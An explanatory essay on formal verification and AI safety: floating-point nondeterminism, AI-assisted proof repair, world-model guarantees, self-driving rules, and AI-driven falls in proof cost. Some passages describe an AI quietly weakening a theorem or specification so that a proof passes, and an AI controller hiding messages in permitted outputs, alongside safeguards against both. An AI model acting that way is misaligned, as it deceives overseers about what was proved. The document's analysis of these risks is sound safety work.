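A model's output can change even when its weights don't. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. In 32-bit arithmetic,

```
(16,777,216 + 1) + 1 = 16,777,216
16,777,216 + (1 + 1) = 16,777,218
```

In the first line, each 1 disappears when the computer rounds the sum. Chips that run language models split long sums into parts and add them in parallel, and how they split a sum can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent a large model the same prompt 1,000 times, with settings that should make it always choose the most likely next piece of text. They got 80 different replies, which all began with the same 102 pieces. When they made the order of the calculations independent of the server's load,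 all 1,000 replies matched, though the model ran more slowly.

A proof that assumes one order of addition may therefore fail to cover the next request, even though nobody has updated anything. A proof can allow for every possible order, but its bounds will be looser.

Developers also change the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. A theorem about the network remains true, but it covers only a stated set of inputs, and the new prompt may fall outside that set. Adding a tool, such as a way to send email, changes what the model's output can cause and usually adds a description of the tool to the prompt.

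These changes affect proofs about the surrounding software much less:

| Change | Proof about the trained network | Proof about the software that runs it | Proof about a permission check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining or fine-tuning | Void | Stands if it covers any weights | Stands |
| Shorter number format | Void unless it covers the new rounding | Needs redoing for the changed calculations | Stands |
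| Different order of arithmetic | Stands only if it allows for every order | Stands only if it allows for every order | Stands |
| New system prompt | Still true, but may not cover the new inputs | Stands | Stands |
| New tool | Still true, but may not cover the new inputs | Stands | Stands, but may not cover the new tool |

A proof about the software that runs a model can still hold after the model is retrained, because the software can treat the weights as an input. Donaldson is working on Keystone, a project that aims to verify such software. Keystone's specification requires the program to calculate the next piece of text as a fixed mathematical function of the weights and the text so far. A proof that covers all weights of the right shape would still apply after fine-tuning.

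### Can AI keep proofs up to date?

In 2021, Klein and Kolanski wrote that automatic proof repair was still at an early stage. AI has since made it far more practical. Wang (2026), in *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs*, describes using OpenAI's coding agent Codex to repair the proof of a garbage collector, a program that frees memory no longer in use. The proof uses tools that rely on CompCert's definition of C, so it is also an example of the reuse that De Millo and colleagues thought wouldn't happen.

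The collector saves time by often checking only recently created objects. Its original proof assumed that no older object ever points to a younger one. This was true as long as programs couldn't modify objects, but the developers wanted to let them. An old object could then hold the only pointer to a young one, and the collector might free memory that was still in use. The new code keeps a record of such pointers and checks them too, so the proof needed a different assumption:

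```
old:   no pointer leads from an older object to a younger one
new:   every pointer from an older object to a younger one is on record
```

Codex proposed the new condition, and Wang decided that it was the right one. The repair took 12 days and involved about 59 hours of Codex activity, 415 human prompts and more than 13,000 uses of tools such as the proof assistant. Codex was especially good at the tedious work of proving that each step of the collector preserved the new condition. But people had already spent over a year on the groundwork, and without a comparison, the amount of time Codex saved is unknown.

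Donaldson thinks the 1979 argument about modified programs would be much weaker if AI could update proofs as code changes. AI agents could also repair Dafny's unstable proofs by adjusting hints and settings until the solver succeeds again. Both jobs suit AI because the checker rejects a wrong attempt and the agent can try again.

### Repairing the proof or changing the claim

The proof assistant accepted Wang's main theorem on 29 April, but two days later a review found that the specification of the C code still contained the old assumption. If it had stayed, the guarantee for the C program would not have covered the situations that the new feature was meant to allow. The mistake came from the original human proof, and the proof assistant could not detect that the assumption was out of date.

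An AI can also change a specification that should have stayed the same. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026) describes a proof about a two-tank system. The proof went through 23 stable versions and 36 broken ones, and Isabelle accepted the result. But a comparison with the original outline showed that definitions, assumptions and even the public claims had changed, though each edit had seemed acceptable on its own.

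*CAPRI* (2026) presents a safeguard, tested on twelve repair tasks. The developer marks the part of a file that the AI may edit. Isabelle checks the proof, and a separate program checks that the AI changed nothing else. This stops the AI from quietly weakening a theorem to make it easier to prove. But a strict ban on changing the specification would also have blocked the correct repair of the garbage collector, so a person still has to decide when the specification should change.

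That person has much less to read than the 20,000 lines De Millo and colleagues imagined, because specifications are usually far shorter than proofs. The seL4 Foundation also tests verified code to see whether the kernel behaves as its developers intended, independently of the specification. If a test fails after a change to the code, the developers can reconsider the specification before anyone updates the proof.

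An outdated specification is hardest to notice when the proof still passes. Suppose a company has proved that its AI agent can't delete customer records without permission, and then gives the agent a tool for sending email. The rule covers only deletion, so the proof still holds and an AI has no broken proof to repair. Someone has to notice that the agent can now email those records to a stranger.

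## Can a proof cover what an AI does in the world?

To prove that an AI agent never injures anyone, engineers would need a world model, which is a mathematical description of the agent's environment and how the agent's actions affect it. Some prominent AI researchers believe such proofs are feasible, and a few believe nothing weaker can keep people safe.

### An adversary cleverer than its makers

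Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the boldest argument, in *Provably safe systems*. They expect AI to become better than people at finding and exploiting flaws. Testers can't find every flaw, and training a model to behave well makes bad behaviour rarer without ruling it out. An adversary cleverer than the system's makers may find whatever they missed, but even it can't do what is provably impossible.

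Under their plan, people would write the specification, and an AI would write a program together with a proof that the program meets it. The AI would not write the proof checker. Computers would not run powerful programs without a valid proof. Drones, laboratory machines and other dangerous devices would have a tamper-resistant chip that checks each action against formal rules before allowing it.

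Most of these programs would be ordinary code, because Tegmark and Omohundro consider neural networks too messy to verify. A network would first learn how to do a job, and AI tools would then turn what it had learned into code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a network that learned to add binary numbers. A tool extracted a Python program from it, and the researchers used Dafny to prove that the program adds any numbers correctly. Addition is an easy case because everyone already agrees on the right answers.

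Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proving a system safe is probably the only way to control superhuman AI. They base this on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every situation consistent with a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it.

This argument is correct if the axioms describe the system completely. If they don't, the violation may occur only in a situation that fits the axioms but not the facts. For example, if the axioms leave out whether a laboratory door is locked, no one can prove from them that it is locked, even if it is. A more serious problem is that a system can be proven safe and still be vulnerable, because a proof rules out only the attacks that the axioms describe. The argument is therefore strongest for software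 that an attacker can reach only through a network connection, since engineers can describe every message that might arrive, and weaker for a drone or a laboratory machine. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves list physical hardware, tamper detection and trustworthy sensors among the unsolved problems.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), whose 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, proposes a more general design. A world model describes what could happen after each of the AI's outputs, and a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification in that model, or puts an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

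Suppose an AI controls a pump that fills a 100-litre tank, and the tank must never overflow. Every minute the AI chooses to add p litres, and people draw off an unknown amount, u:

```
world model:     next level = level + p − u,   where u ≥ 0
specification:   level ≤ 100
verifier:        allow p only if level + p ≤ 100
```

The verifier allows p only if the tank could hold all the water with nobody drawing any off. People can only lower the level, so if the tank starts with at most 100 litres, it will still have at most 100 litres a minute later. The same reasoning applies to every later minute. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI chooses p, so it holds even if the AI is a network that nobody understands.

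The model allows for everything people might do, and doesn't predict how much water they will use either. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) calls this kind of model a sound overapproximation. Such a model can be vague as long as it never excludes something that can happen.

This one does exclude something. If three litres of rain leak into a full tank, the tank overflows, although the theorem about the model is still true. Dalrymple and colleagues show how to allow for such errors. If the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, the specification will hold for n steps with a probability of at least

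```
(1 − ε)ⁿ
```

If the model has a one-in-a-million chance (ε) of being wrong each minute, the guarantee against overflow is about 99.9% for a day but only about 59% for a year. The real chance of avoiding an overflow may be much higher, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. But ε has to be estimated from observations, such as rainfall records, and those are little help against an adversary, who could empty a bucket into the tank to make it overflow.

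Errors in a world model can have far worse consequences. Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) recounts that on 5 October 1960 an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. Its radar signals were reflecting off the rising Moon. Officers doubted the warning, partly because the Soviet leader Khrushchev was in New York at the time. Nobody had proved the software correct, but Smith points out that a proof would not have helped, because the designers hadn't thought of the Moon.

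### Fetzer's objection

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification* (1988) that nobody can prove how a program will behave on a physical machine. Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, quotes the core of the argument, which is that computers are "complex causal systems" whose behavior people can know only from experience, and never with certainty. A proof can be conclusive about an abstract algorithm, but not about the computer that runs it, which might overheat.

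The article drew many angry letters. Three verification researchers replied that a physical logic gate behaves so much like its mathematical counterpart that the difference hardly matters. They added that if no mathematical model could be useful, physical science would be impossible too. Ladkin gives a quicker refutation in *Fetzer* (2019), a message to a mailing list. He points out that every program satisfies a specification that is always true, and the proof takes one step. This disproves the literal claim that verification is impossible, but such a proof has no practical value.

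Barwise's better answer is that a theorem about a model also holds for the machine to the extent that the model fits, and showing that it fits requires evidence from outside mathematics. Computers are unusually easy to model because people designed them. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) adds that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks proofs make testing unnecessary. The seL4 team, for example, still tests the kernel's speed and how well it works with other software.

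Fetzer was right that no theorem alone can guarantee what a machine will do. This has mattered little for seL4, given the clean record of its verified code. It matters more when there are attackers, because some have broken into verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. The weather and crowds of pedestrians aren't designed to match a mathematical model, as chip makers work hard to ensure their products do.

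### How much of the world can anyone model?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, uses this difference to argue against guarantees for AI. The Perseverance rover's landing software had been formally verified for internal errors, but nobody had proved that the spacecraft would land safely. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, eliminating every software failure would raise the success rate only from about 50% to 60%.

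Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops a widely used software testing tool, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because other people can test a written assumption, but the result is then only as reliable as their tests.

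Dickson also objects that the most worrying threats are too complex to model. To predict exactly how a new virus would affect people, researchers would have to simulate it inside a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Ammann answers that a guarantee doesn't need an exact prediction. To show that a virus can't infect people, researchers could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells to see whether any pair would let the virus in. Each check would involve a patch of cell membrane only 100 nanometres in radius. The method would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann concedes it is too hard for now.

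Checking whether genetic material helps a virus enter a cell is a much smaller problem than simulating a body, but genetic material can be dangerous in other ways, for example by making bacteria produce a toxin. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest an even more modest goal, a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. Engineers could prove that such a machine compares every order with a list and rejects the matches. The proof would concern ordinary software, and biologists would have to decide what belonged on the list.

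People are even harder to model than viruses. A commenter on Ammann's Alignment Forum post asked how anyone could build a sound overapproximation of human psychology. A model that let people respond in any way would be sound, but under that model almost nothing an AI told them could be proved safe. Ammann accepts much of this, and recommends the approach for well-understood systems such as power grids and supply chains but not for chatbots.

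Dickson also argues that nobody can measure the starting conditions fully. When Google researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the data took up 1.4 petabytes. Here Ammann has the better argument, at least for simple systems, because limits on the measurements are often enough. If the tank's gauge can be wrong by up to two litres, the verifier needs only a small change:

```
allow p only if reading + 2 + p ≤ 100
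```

This works because an error of two litres stays that size. In a chaotic system, small errors grow quickly, until the model has to allow for almost any outcome. For this reason, Ammann excludes systems dominated by chaos.

Dickson expects any guarantee to cover only a short time, but a short guarantee can still be useful with a reliable backup. Suppose the tank also has a large drain. The verifier could let the AI continue as long as the drain could still prevent an overflow after the AI's next few steps. A monitor could also open the drain whenever the level rose faster than the pump alone could raise it, as it would in rain. This design suits harm that builds up slowly and that someone can stop, but it would be much less useful for a released virus or a leaked password.

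An AI might also look for effects that the model leaves out. The pump controller could follow every rule and still encode a message to someone in the amounts it chose. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that only one solution is acceptable, so that the AI could only give that solution or refuse to answer, which would limit it to one bit of information. But few practical tasks have only one acceptable answer, and there would be no need for an AI to control the pump if it had no choice about the amounts.

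It can also be hard to know whether a proof describes the actual machine, which might have a manufacturing defect or hidden back door. Ammann proposes cryptographic checks that link each proof to a particular system. These can show that nobody has swapped the software, but people would still have to trust or inspect the hardware.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), warns that a proof could become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. This seems less pressing than the risk that engineers will overlook something ordinary, such as rain, which is far more likely in practice. Dalrymple and colleagues would guard against errors in physical theory by requiring the system to stay in conditions where current theories are known to be accurate.

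### Trains and aircraft

Railway engineers prove that trains will stay apart if certain assumptions hold, so Dickson's claim that no engineered system has a formal guarantee about its physical behaviour is true only of unconditional guarantees. Engineers can prove this partly because the environment is restricted. Rails determine where a train can go, one operator controls all the trains, and on Paris Métro line 14, screens along the platforms keep people off the track.

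They also leave physical margins. A train that travels at speed v and slows at a steady rate b stops within v²/(2b). At 20 metres per second, a train that slows by one metre per second every second needs 200 metres. If the software calculates with a rate of only 0.8, it allows 250 metres, which leaves a margin of 50 metres for a wet rail or a worn brake.

The software proof assumes the figure of 0.8. Other engineers have to establish it by testing trains in bad conditions, and maintenance crews have to make sure it stays true. The proof can't make up for poor work here, as with the braking model of the HACMS ground vehicle.

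Aircraft fly in a less restricted environment, but engineers understand the forces on a wing well, and air traffic controllers keep other aircraft away. Dalrymple and colleagues mention aircraft control systems as a case where engineers could write the world model by hand. The proofs about Airbus's flight software described earlier cover errors inside the computer. Engineers use wind tunnels and test flights to check how the aircraft itself responds, and they normally design its structure to withstand one and a half times the greatest load they expect in service.

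There is a precedent for the kind of conditional guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues want, but it comes from places where people spent decades simplifying the world and measuring what remained.

### Safety rules for self-driving cars

Public roads are less orderly than railways but much easier to describe than human psychology. In 2017, researchers at the company Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for driving without causing a crash. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, a post that defends provable safety, uses these rules as its main example.

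One rule sets the distance a car must keep from the car in front. In a simplified form, it is

```
safe gap = v·t + v²/(2b) − w²/(2B)
```

Here v is the speed of the car behind, t is its response time, and b is the weakest braking it will apply. The speed of the car in front is w, and B is the hardest that car can brake. The first two terms give the greatest distance the car behind could need to stop, and the last gives the shortest distance in which the car in front could stop. If the gap is larger than the difference, the cars can't collide. (The full rule also lets the car behind accelerate before it responds.)

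Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, the response time is half a second, b is 4 and B is 8. The safe gap is about 71 metres. If worn tyres reduce b to 3, the safe gap rises to about 109 metres, so the car behind could crash while obeying the rule as programmed. It could also crash if the car in front hit a lorry and stopped much faster than its brakes would allow.

A neural network could still do the driving. A simpler, verified program would check each of its decisions and block any that broke the rules, much as the verifier limits the pump. The whole argument for the car's safety would then combine proofs with other kinds of evidence:

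| Part of the argument | Evidence | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The operating-system kernel works correctly | Proof | The hardware doesn't match its model |
| The checking program enforces the rules | Proof | The rules omit a dangerous situation |
| The car can brake as hard as assumed | Vehicle tests and maintenance | Ice or worn tyres |
| The sensors and perception software report the surroundings correctly | Measured failure rates | A missed pedestrian or a wrong distance |
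| Other people behave as assumed | Traffic law and observation | Someone runs into the road |

Perception is the weakest part. The checking program removes the need to trust the network that drives, but it usually gets its distances from other trained networks, which still have to be trustworthy. If they miss a pedestrian, the program will apply its rules correctly, but as if no one were there.

Engineers can add different kinds of sensor. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss one object in 10,000, and their failures are independent, both will miss the same object once in 100 million times. But heavy snow can blind both at once, so multiplying the two rates could make the car seem far safer than it is. Dalrymple and colleagues would have the car monitor whether conditions still match its world model and switch to a more cautious backup if they don't, but the monitor would also need sensors.

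The rules also define safety in terms of blame. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* argues that nobody can expect a car to avoid every negligent or malicious driver, and that people don't blame a driver when someone has removed a stop sign. Blame is a reasonable standard for a court, but a passenger may care more about the chance of being hurt than about who caused the crash.

Designers could protect passengers better by assuming that other road users will behave worse, but the car would become harder to use. If designers assumed the car in front could stop instantly, the safe gap in the example would grow from 71 metres to about 128, and other drivers would keep moving into the space.

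## How far has AI cut the cost of proofs?

Engineers know how to verify some of the software in a self-driving car, such as the kernel and the program that checks each driving decision. Whether anyone does it depends largely on the price. A proof is worth buying when

```
specification + proof + upkeep  <  expected loss from the bugs the proof removes
```

The right side depends on how many bugs would get past every other check, how likely each one is to do harm, and how much harm it would do.

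Kleppmann argues that for most software, a proof has cost more than the bugs it would prevent. His example is the seL4 microkernel, whose proof took 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C, or about half a person-day per line. At that rate, proving a program of 100,000 lines would take about 230 person-years. If a proof engineer costs $200,000 a year, the proof would be worthwhile only if it prevented more than $45 million in losses.

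In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would make proofs vastly cheaper and bring verification into the mainstream. Specialists still had to guide the models, but he expected the work to become fully automatic within a few years. He also expected AI to increase demand for proofs, because people would rather have a proof than review all the code an AI had written. He suspected that the main obstacle would then be cultural, since engineers would have to realise that proofs had become practical.

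Even if AI makes proofs much faster to write, the other two kinds of work remain. If AI cut the effort for seL4's 11-person-year proof by a factor of 100, the proof would take about six person-weeks, a third of the effort that went into the abstract specification. The combined effort for the specification and proof would fall by a factor of only about 26.

### Proving seL4's theorems again

AI's first contributions saved experts some work but didn't replace them. Galois found that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps but needed an expert "project manager" to guide it through the whole job. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that at about the same time, in July 2025, the company's engineers took four person-weeks to prove that every transaction a blockchain design accepts can pay its fees. They proved this for a model of the design, and coding agents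 were then much less effective at such work.

seL4 offers a more systematic test, because its developers have published about 20,000 theorems with human proofs. Researchers can give an AI the statement of a theorem, withhold the proof, and let Isabelle check whatever the AI produces. The results come from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, and He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*.

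| System | seL4 theorems tested | Share proved |
|---|---|---|
| Selene, using GPT-4 | 340 selected theorems | 27% |
| FVEL, using small retrained models | 1,077 theorems from across the project | 8% |
| AutoReal, by Zhang and colleagues | All 660 in a set the project calls important | 52% |
| Search system by He and colleagues | The FVEL benchmark | Up to 78% |

The success rates of 27%, 52% and 78% come from different test sets, so they don't show steady progress on a single test. Selene's theorems were relatively easy, with human proofs of one to five steps, and nearly 40% of them needed only one line. Selene's success rate was 20% according to He and colleagues. AutoReal was tested on an unfiltered set covering all ten categories of seL4 proof, so it probably improved on Selene by more than the difference in percentages. The fairest comparison is between the two systems tested on FVEL's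 benchmark, where the rate rose from 8% to as much as 78%.

Both of the newer systems use small models. AutoReal's model has seven billion parameters and writes a whole proof in one go after reading the relevant definitions and earlier lemmas. In the other system, by He and colleagues, a model suggests one step at a time. Isabelle runs the step, and a program tries to repair it if it fails. Other tools then look for counterexamples to what remains to be proved, so the system doesn't waste time trying to prove something false. The system continues from the most promising position, and if the search gets stuck, it hands the remaining goal to Sledgehammer, Isabelle's automatic prover.

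One of the theorems is that swapping two capabilities never leaves a pointer to something that no longer exists. The human proof has three steps. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 both failed to prove it, partly because they relied on lemmas that don't exist, and several rounds of error messages didn't help. Those models are about a year old, so their failure is poor evidence about what today's agents could do.

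These percentages also don't translate directly into savings. Someone had already worked out what to prove and supplied the lemmas leading up to it, which was much of the original labour. A lemma with a one-line proof counts as much as a theorem with a very long one, so the unproved 22% could contain most of the work. seL4's proofs are also public, so a model's original training data may have included some of them. Zhang and colleagues kept the test proofs out of the data they used for retraining, but they started from an existing model.

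He and colleagues also measured labour more directly, and found that experts' proof-writing fell by 79.8% on average when they worked with the system. If the same saving had applied to seL4's 11 person-years, a little over two would have remained, which is still several times the effort that the specification took.

### Turning fuzz tests into specifications

The largest project so far avoided most of the work of writing specifications. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the project with Theorem, a start-up that combines AI with formal methods.

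The specifications came from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. To fuzz a library, a developer writes a small program with an entry point that accepts any string of bytes and passes it to the library's code. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on a large number of open-source libraries. The same small program can define a theorem:

```
fuzz test:   for each input tried,         the program exits normally
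theorem:     for every input under 64 MiB, the program exits normally
```

The number of possible inputs under 64 MiB has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), exiting normally means finishing without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Assertions can strengthen the theorem. If a fuzz test compresses its input, decompresses it and asserts that the result matches the original, a proof has to show that the two always match.

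Claude proved the property for 239 entry points. Developers had already written the fuzz tests for a different purpose, much as IEEE 754 had defined correct rounding before anyone tried to prove a circuit correct. So the team could move from one library to the next without asking its maintainers what the code was supposed to do.

Verifying compiled code also helped, because the proofs don't depend on the compiler and one mathematical description of the processor can be used for every library. Verifying source code would require a definition of each programming language.

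The theorems cover only a single thread running on a RISC-V processor under a modelled version of Linux. They don't cover the compiled code that runs on most laptops and servers, which use x86 processors, or on most phones, which use ARM. They also don't cover parts of a library that the 239 entry points never reach. A library could give a wrong answer to every input without violating a theorem, as long as it never crashed or failed an assertion.

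Along the way, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Any input that causes a crash blocks the proof, even if a random test is unlikely to hit it.

People still did some of the work. Anthropic lists 15 authors, and several were already experts in verification. Dino Distefano helped create Infer, the tool Facebook uses to check code changes, and Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal had worked on the compact proofs about small transformers. Even if all 15 had worked full time for a year, they would have spent only about six person-weeks on each library. The seL4 team spent far longer on a single kernel, but proved a much stronger property.

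### Why a longer proof can be cheaper

seL4 needed about 23 lines of proof for each line of C. For cJSON, a parser for a common data format, the AI-written proof runs to about 630,000 lines for 391 lines of C, or roughly 1,600 to one. By that measure, verification has become 70 times harder.

The number of lines in a proof no longer shows how much labour it took. The seL4 team produced about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year. At that rate, the cJSON proof would have taken 63 person-years. Reports of the whole project's length differ. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives its figure in the headline, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) says a billion. Even 180 million lines would have taken 18,000 person-years at the seL4 rate, and people plainly did not do that much work.

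When people wrote proofs by hand, as in the seL4 projects, every line took time, so length was a reasonable guide to effort. An AI has much less reason to be brief and can write out a hundred similar cases where a person would look for a lemma that covers them all. Proofs about compiled code are also longer, because one line of C can become several machine instructions and the proof has to account for each.

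Writing out the cJSON proof once would cost only about $160 if each line takes ten tokens, the pieces of text that language models produce, and a million tokens cost $25. The actual cost would be higher because agents reason before they write and throw away failed attempts. It would depend on how much computing they used, not on the number of lines in the finished proof.

The computing bill, the hours people spend guiding the agents, and the amount of text that someone has to read and trust are now better measures of a proof's cost than its length. Length still has some effect on upkeep, because a proof assistant has to process all the lines again when the code changes, and a repetitive proof may break in many places at once.

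### Signal's encryption

Fuzz tests can supply only simple properties. Google DeepMind chose a harder one in November 2026, when it used its system AlphaProof Code to verify parts of libsignal, the software that encrypts messages in the Signal app. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe a division of labour between people and AI:

- A person guides an agent that writes the specification in Lean.
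- Other agents look for proofs without human help.
- The system accepts a proof only if Lean's checker confirms that it proves the approved specification.

The properties are the ones cryptographers care about, such as forward secrecy (someone who steals a phone's current keys can't read earlier messages) and post-compromise security (a conversation can become secret again after such a theft). The proofs cover the opening handshake, in which two phones agree on keys, and the method that keeps changing those keys afterwards. They apply to machine code for 64-bit ARM processors.

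The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, although DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives only "over three million". The 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that the proofs depend on are more useful for estimating human work, because someone has to trust them. They are about five times as long as seL4's abstract specification, but the comparison is rough because the seL4 figure doesn't include a description of the processor.

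This project is the better evidence that AI has changed what verification can do. Like the teams working on WireGuard, DeepMind's agents had to prove properties of existing code without changing it. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe their proofs as the first to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

They verified only part of the library, however. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the proofs concern a small test program that uses libsignal for conversations between two people. The proofs don't cover group chats, for example.

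### Other processors and other kinds of code

The restriction to RISC-V may not last long. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 30 October 2026) presents a proof that covers a complete Linux program, including its built-in standard C library, running on an x86 processor. Leip, who works for the security company Zellic, believes it is the first published proof of its kind. The x86 instruction set is much harder to describe mathematically than RISC-V, and the project relied on expert guidance as well as AI. The proof covers only one program so far, but the team wants to reuse the framework for others.

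Cheap proofs also make it practical to verify code that people would otherwise hesitate to write. Verified Garbage (2026) is an experimental cryptography library that language models wrote in assembly, the human-readable form of machine code. It includes every algorithm that a popular Python cryptography package uses, in versions for six instruction sets. For each version, a Lean proof shows that the code matches the algorithm and takes the same time whatever the secret data is. Assembly is fast but hard to review, so developers normally use it sparingly. In this library they can optimise it as much as they like, because the proof would fail if they made a mistake. The inequality at the start of this section leaves out the benefit of being able to optimise safely, which also helped persuade Amazon to check its designs.

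Specifications are harder to get when the code is the only precise definition of what it should do. Andrews and Zhang (2026) faced this problem in *Formalizing CPython*, which covers the program that runs almost all Python code. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line, test each copy against the original on tens of thousands of inputs, and then prove theorems about the copy. A second agent reviewed each function. By 9 November the agents had finished 4,071 functions, about 16% of the code, with 18,898 theorems and lemmas.

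That is a lot of formal mathematics for a project with two named authors. But the proofs apply to the copies, and only testing checks that the copies match the C code people run. The work also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

Theorem's *lf-lean* looks for a general way to reduce the work of writing specifications. People write a generator that produces specifications for a whole class of tasks, rather than writing each one separately. For translation between two proof assistants, for example, the generator could apply the rule that each new statement must be equivalent to the old one. A person would have to think about that rule only once, however many statements the AI translated. This works best where one rule fits many tasks, and it would help much less with a kernel where every request does something different.

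Theorem also compares AI's progress on verified software with its progress on ordinary programming, using the evaluator METR's measure of the length of tasks an AI can complete. It concludes that verified work appears to be catching up. Theorem sells verification, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the Signal and OSS-Fuzz projects suggest the same thing.

### Kleppmann's prediction after a year

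Kleppmann was right that AI would make proofs cheaper, at least for some properties. An AI company can now prove that hundreds of entry points don't crash, which would have been impractical by hand. Proofs have come closest to full automation where the specification already exists, as with the fuzz tests. The Signal and x86 projects still needed people to guide part of the work.

Whether verification has become mainstream is harder to judge. Keles thinks it has, citing the rapid growth in verification start-ups and noting that the people behind leading coding tools now talk about formal methods. Keles also guesses that AI has increased the volume of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold. These are signs of interest and output, but they don't show that most software teams use proofs. The largest projects came from AI companies, which can use their own models and have a reason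 to show what those models can do.

Ordinary developers may be taking up a cheaper version. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) report that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Opus 5.5 to formalise one of the company's programming tools. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, welcome this as a way of finding bugs but note that it doesn't show the code is correct. They say the difficult part is now choosing specifications, models and assumptions, as Kleppmann expected.

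*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* predicts that some obstacles will remain after proofs stop being expensive, including the size of large projects and the inertia of organisations. If library maintainers paid to update the proofs with every release, that would be a convincing sign that verification had become mainstream. A one-off demonstration tests this upkeep less than any other part of the cost.

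### Does cheaper bug-finding make proofs less valuable?

AI has also made it cheaper to find bugs without proving anything. If developers use it to remove most of the bugs before release, a proof has fewer left to prevent, so the right side of the inequality shrinks. But attackers can use the same tools, which makes each remaining bug more dangerous. A simple example with invented numbers shows how the two effects compete:

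| Situation | Exploitable bugs left | Chance that attackers use each one | Expected attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| With AI, attackers improve modestly | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| With AI, attackers improve greatly | 10 | 30% | 3 |

In both cases with AI, developers remove 90% of the bugs. A proof that removed the rest would be worth half as much as before in the first case and one and a half times as much in the second. A proof loses value only if the number of bugs falls by a larger factor than the danger of each remaining bug rises.

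Developers are still a long way from removing 90% of the bugs that AI can find. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Maintainers may have received some of the others too recently to fix them, and may have fixed some without telling Anthropic. Still, defenders are worst off when a flaw is known but unpatched. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that cheap proofs could free defenders from racing to patch each new vulnerability. Galois makes its money from formal methods, but the backlog supports its argument.

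The balance could change if maintainers also use AI to write and test the patches. The value of a proof would then depend largely on whether attackers and defenders find the same bugs. If both use similar models, attackers may miss the same bugs as defenders, and a proof would add little. But software often stays in use for years, and an attacker in 2028 will have better models than the developer who checked the code in 2026. A proof that no input can crash the program will still hold, however good the attacker's models are.

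Testing has a clearer advantage over proof where nobody has written a specification. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers bugs that break a program's unwritten rules, such as a shop's rule against paying the same refund twice. These bugs rarely cause a crash, so ordinary fuzz tests miss them, and so would a proof based on those tests. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest methods worked best. A model can guess from the code what the developers probably intended and report something that looks wrong, whereas someone would have to write the refund rule down before anyone could prove that the shop follows it.

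A bug report is also easier to check than a claim of correctness. Keles points out that when testing finds a bug, a person can confirm it from the report, while a proof covers every case and depends on definitions that are harder to judge. A company with a limited budget may sensibly start with AI bug-finding and buy proofs only for code where one missed bug would be very expensive.

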